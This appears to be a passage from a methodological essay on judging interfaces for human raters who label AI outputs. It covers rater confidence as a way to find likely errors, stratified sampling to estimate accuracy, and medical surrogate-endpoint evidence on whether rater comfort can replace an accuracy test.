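Raters' average confidence is a poor guide to which of two interfaces produces more accurate judgments, but within one interface, their confidence may still show which judgments are more likely to be wrong.

Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, tested something close to this with 187 pathologists. Each classified 48 skin samples and said whether they would want a second opinion. The researchers then combined the pathologists' independent diagnoses to work out how different review policies would perform. When two diagnoses disagreed, a third pathologist's diagnosis settled the case.

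| Samples that get a second opinion | Share of diagnoses reviewed | Share misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 47.9% |
| Those for which the first pathologist wants one | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| All | 100% | 44.8% |

Reviewing a random 43 percent of diagnoses should give 43 percent of the full benefit, or about 1.3 percentage points. Reviewing the ones the pathologists wanted reviewed gave 2.4 points, so their doubts were informative.

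But even with a second opinion on every sample, 44.8 percent of diagnoses were wrong, because pathologists often made the same mistakes. The second opinions halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe, from 6.3 to 3.1 percent, but the share that were not severe enough stayed at about 42 percent. Pathologists were also least likely to want a second opinion when they thought a sample was benign, so a cancer they mistook for a harmless mole was less likely to get one.

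A hypothetical batch of 1,000 labels shows how much a developer can gain, and miss, by rechecking only the doubtful ones:

| Rater's confidence | Labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Medium | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| High | 500 | 40 | 8% |

Rechecking the 200 low-confidence labels is a good use of reviewers' time, because it finds 41 percent of the errors with a fifth of the work of rechecking the whole batch. But 85 errors remain, and a developer who applied the error rate in the rechecked labels to the whole batch would estimate that 30 percent were wrong, when the true figure is 14.5 percent.

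*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this problem for AI models' stated confidence, and the arithmetic is the same for people's. The developer checks a random sample from every confidence band and weights each band's accuracy by its size. In the example, that gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.5 × 92% = 85.5%, which is correct. The confidence ratings don't have to be well calibrated, because they are used only to sort the labels into groups. Sampling more from large bands makes the estimate more accurate. In simulations with 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each band's sample was proportional to its size and 4.6 points when all bands had equal samples.

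Raters' more confident judgments are more likely to be correct in some groups of raters but not in others. In *dopanim* (2024), people labeling photos of similar-looking animals were right more often when they were more confident, though they overestimated their accuracy when they were very sure. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), accuracy rose with confidence in one group of ten people but fell as confidence rose in another. The groups are tiny, but the result is a good reason to compare confidence with accuracy on items with known answers before relying on confidence.

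Xu and colleagues collected confidence ratings from 420 people without AI suggestions. For the majority's answers, the Brier score was .253, slightly worse than reporting 50 percent confidence every time. Recalibrating the ratings improved it only to .222. The researchers then tested rules that used people's and the AI's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The best rule was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone.

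Weak confidence ratings were only part of the problem, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 percent of the questions. There was more to gain on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. One rule using the confidence ratings of both people and the AI reached 41.8 percent accuracy on these, but always choosing correctly between the two would have reached 53.3 percent.

Developers can also give confident labels more weight. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) first adjusts each person's confidence according to how often others agreed with them when they reported that level. This corrects for someone who always claims to be 95 percent sure. But the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so people who confidently share a popular mistake still get too much weight. Adjusting confidence according to how well each person does on items with planted errors would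 avoid this.

Developers shouldn't penalize raters for reporting low confidence. If admitting doubt leads to lower pay or extra work, raters will have a reason to hide it.

### When comfort could replace an accuracy test

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, because the outcome they care about takes too long to observe. Developers do much the same thing when they judge interfaces by rater satisfaction.

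The number of extra heartbeats after a heart attack is one surrogate that failed. Patients who had many were at greater risk of dying, so doctors hoped that suppressing them would save lives. In a trial that began in 1987, researchers gave 755 patients either encainide or flecainide and gave 743 a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes. But patients who took them were 2.5 times as likely to die, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

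A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes very well and still fail to predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) describe breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Those with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the risk of a later relapse or similar event (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this early response explained only 3 percent of the variation in its effect on later events.

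Buyse and colleagues describe three reasons for such a gap, and each could apply to raters:

- Something else may affect both measures. Patients with milder disease do better on both, just as skilled raters may be both more comfortable and more accurate.
- The treatment may affect the outcome directly. An interface that hides a source document can lower accuracy however comfortable it is.
- People may react to the surrogate. Doctors treat patients who respond poorly more aggressively, and raters who feel unsure may look up more facts.

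To find out whether comfort can replace an accuracy test, a developer needs many trials that each compare two interfaces and measure both. Each trial is one data point in a regression:

accuracy differenceᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁ × comfort differenceᵢ + errorᵢ

Here i is the trial, and both differences are the new interface's score minus the old one's. *Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* gives Daniels and Hughes's conditions for a perfect surrogate. The intercept λ₀ must be zero, so that no difference in comfort means no difference in accuracy. The slope λ₁ must not be zero and the error must have no variance, so that the comfort difference predicts the accuracy difference exactly. A developer who chooses the more comfortable interface to improve accuracy also needs the slope to be positive.

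In practice there will be some error. Suppose λ₀ is 0, each extra point on the System Usability Scale goes with 0.2 points of accuracy, and the error has a standard deviation of 3 points. An interface that scores 10 points higher on comfort should be 2 points more accurate, but the 95 percent range runs from about 4 points worse to 8 points better. The comfort difference would have to be about 29 points for the whole range to be above zero. Medical researchers call the smallest such difference the surrogate threshold effect. This calculation treats the regression line as known exactly, so the real threshold would be higher.

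According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, Germany's health technology agency accepts a surrogate if the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the true outcome has a lower confidence limit above .85. A developer who observed a correlation of .95 would need about 15 trials to meet this standard, and one who observed .90 would need about 86. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the agency's cutoffs arbitrary, and a developer could reasonably accept a lower one, since a poor interface is easier to reverse than a harmful drug approval. Still, the handful of published comparisons of feedback interfaces is far too small, especially as they used different tasks and questions.

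The trials also have to be large enough. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied the same problem with 307 tests of changes to an online recommendation system. Applied to interfaces, their formula is

usable correlation = true correlation / √(1 + N/V)

where N is the variance of the random error in a trial's comfort difference, and V is the variance of the true comfort differences between interfaces. If the true correlation is .8 and N equals V, the usable correlation is only .57. The same question about comfort can therefore be a useful guide in a large trial and a poor one in a small trial.

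Measuring comfort and accuracy with the same raters also produces a correlation between the two across trials that has nothing to do with the interfaces. Even if two interfaces are identical, one group may by chance include more skilled raters, who are both more comfortable and more accurate. The developer can avoid this by randomly splitting the raters in each trial, then estimating the comfort difference from one half and the accuracy difference from the other.

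Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, used this kind of split on 262 experiments at Zalando, an online retailer. The apparent benefit of one method for choosing a metric rose from .249 to .562 when the same customers supplied both the decision and its measured payoff. Provenzano also found that removing the shared error can make it harder to rank possible metrics when there are few experiments. So the shared error might help a developer decide whether to ask raters about ease or usefulness, but it would exaggerate how well either predicts accuracy.

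Even if ratings of ease, confidence or preference correlate well with feedback quality, they may not be a reliable substitute for measuring it. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated cancer screening trials in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*. They found a correlation of .61 for a surrogate that fully accounted for the benefit of screening, and .41 for one that accounted for none of it. They recommend supporting the use of a surrogate with causal reasoning. For a feedback interface, this means explaining how greater comfort would help raters find errors, and checking that it does.

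A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In one set of trials for advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened explained 98 percent of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later set, after more treatments had become available, it explained 46 percent. A link between comfort and accuracy could weaken in the same way when raters start judging a new model whose mistakes are harder to see.

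### Testing frequent changes

A developer who changes an interface every week can't run a trial with 320 raters each time, but comfort ratings can help find faults early. The developer can then run a small accuracy test before adopting a design.

For the early check, ten or so raters could try a new design for half an hour. The developer then fixes whatever the raters can't find, read or understand, and investigates any poor ratings. If the ratings are good, that means only that the design is ready for an accuracy test. A high workload alone shouldn't rule out a design.

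The accuracy test can reuse a fixed set of 100 items with reference labels. If 40 raters judge 25 items each, each interface gets 1,000 judgments, which take about 17 hours at a minute each. If accuracy is around 75 percent and each rater's judgments have a correlation of .05, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. It should detect a serious loss of accuracy, but it could easily miss a loss of 2 points. Small losses can add up, so the developer should sometimes run a larger trial that compares the current interface with one from many versions ago.

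A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Raters may remember the items, and a developer who picks the best of 20 designs on the same 100 items will partly be selecting for luck. Replacing some items regularly and holding others back for a final check reduces both problems.

Even a minor-looking change needs an accuracy test if it affects how much of an answer raters see, the order in which they see the answers, or the advice beside them, but changes like correcting a typo in a menu don't need one.
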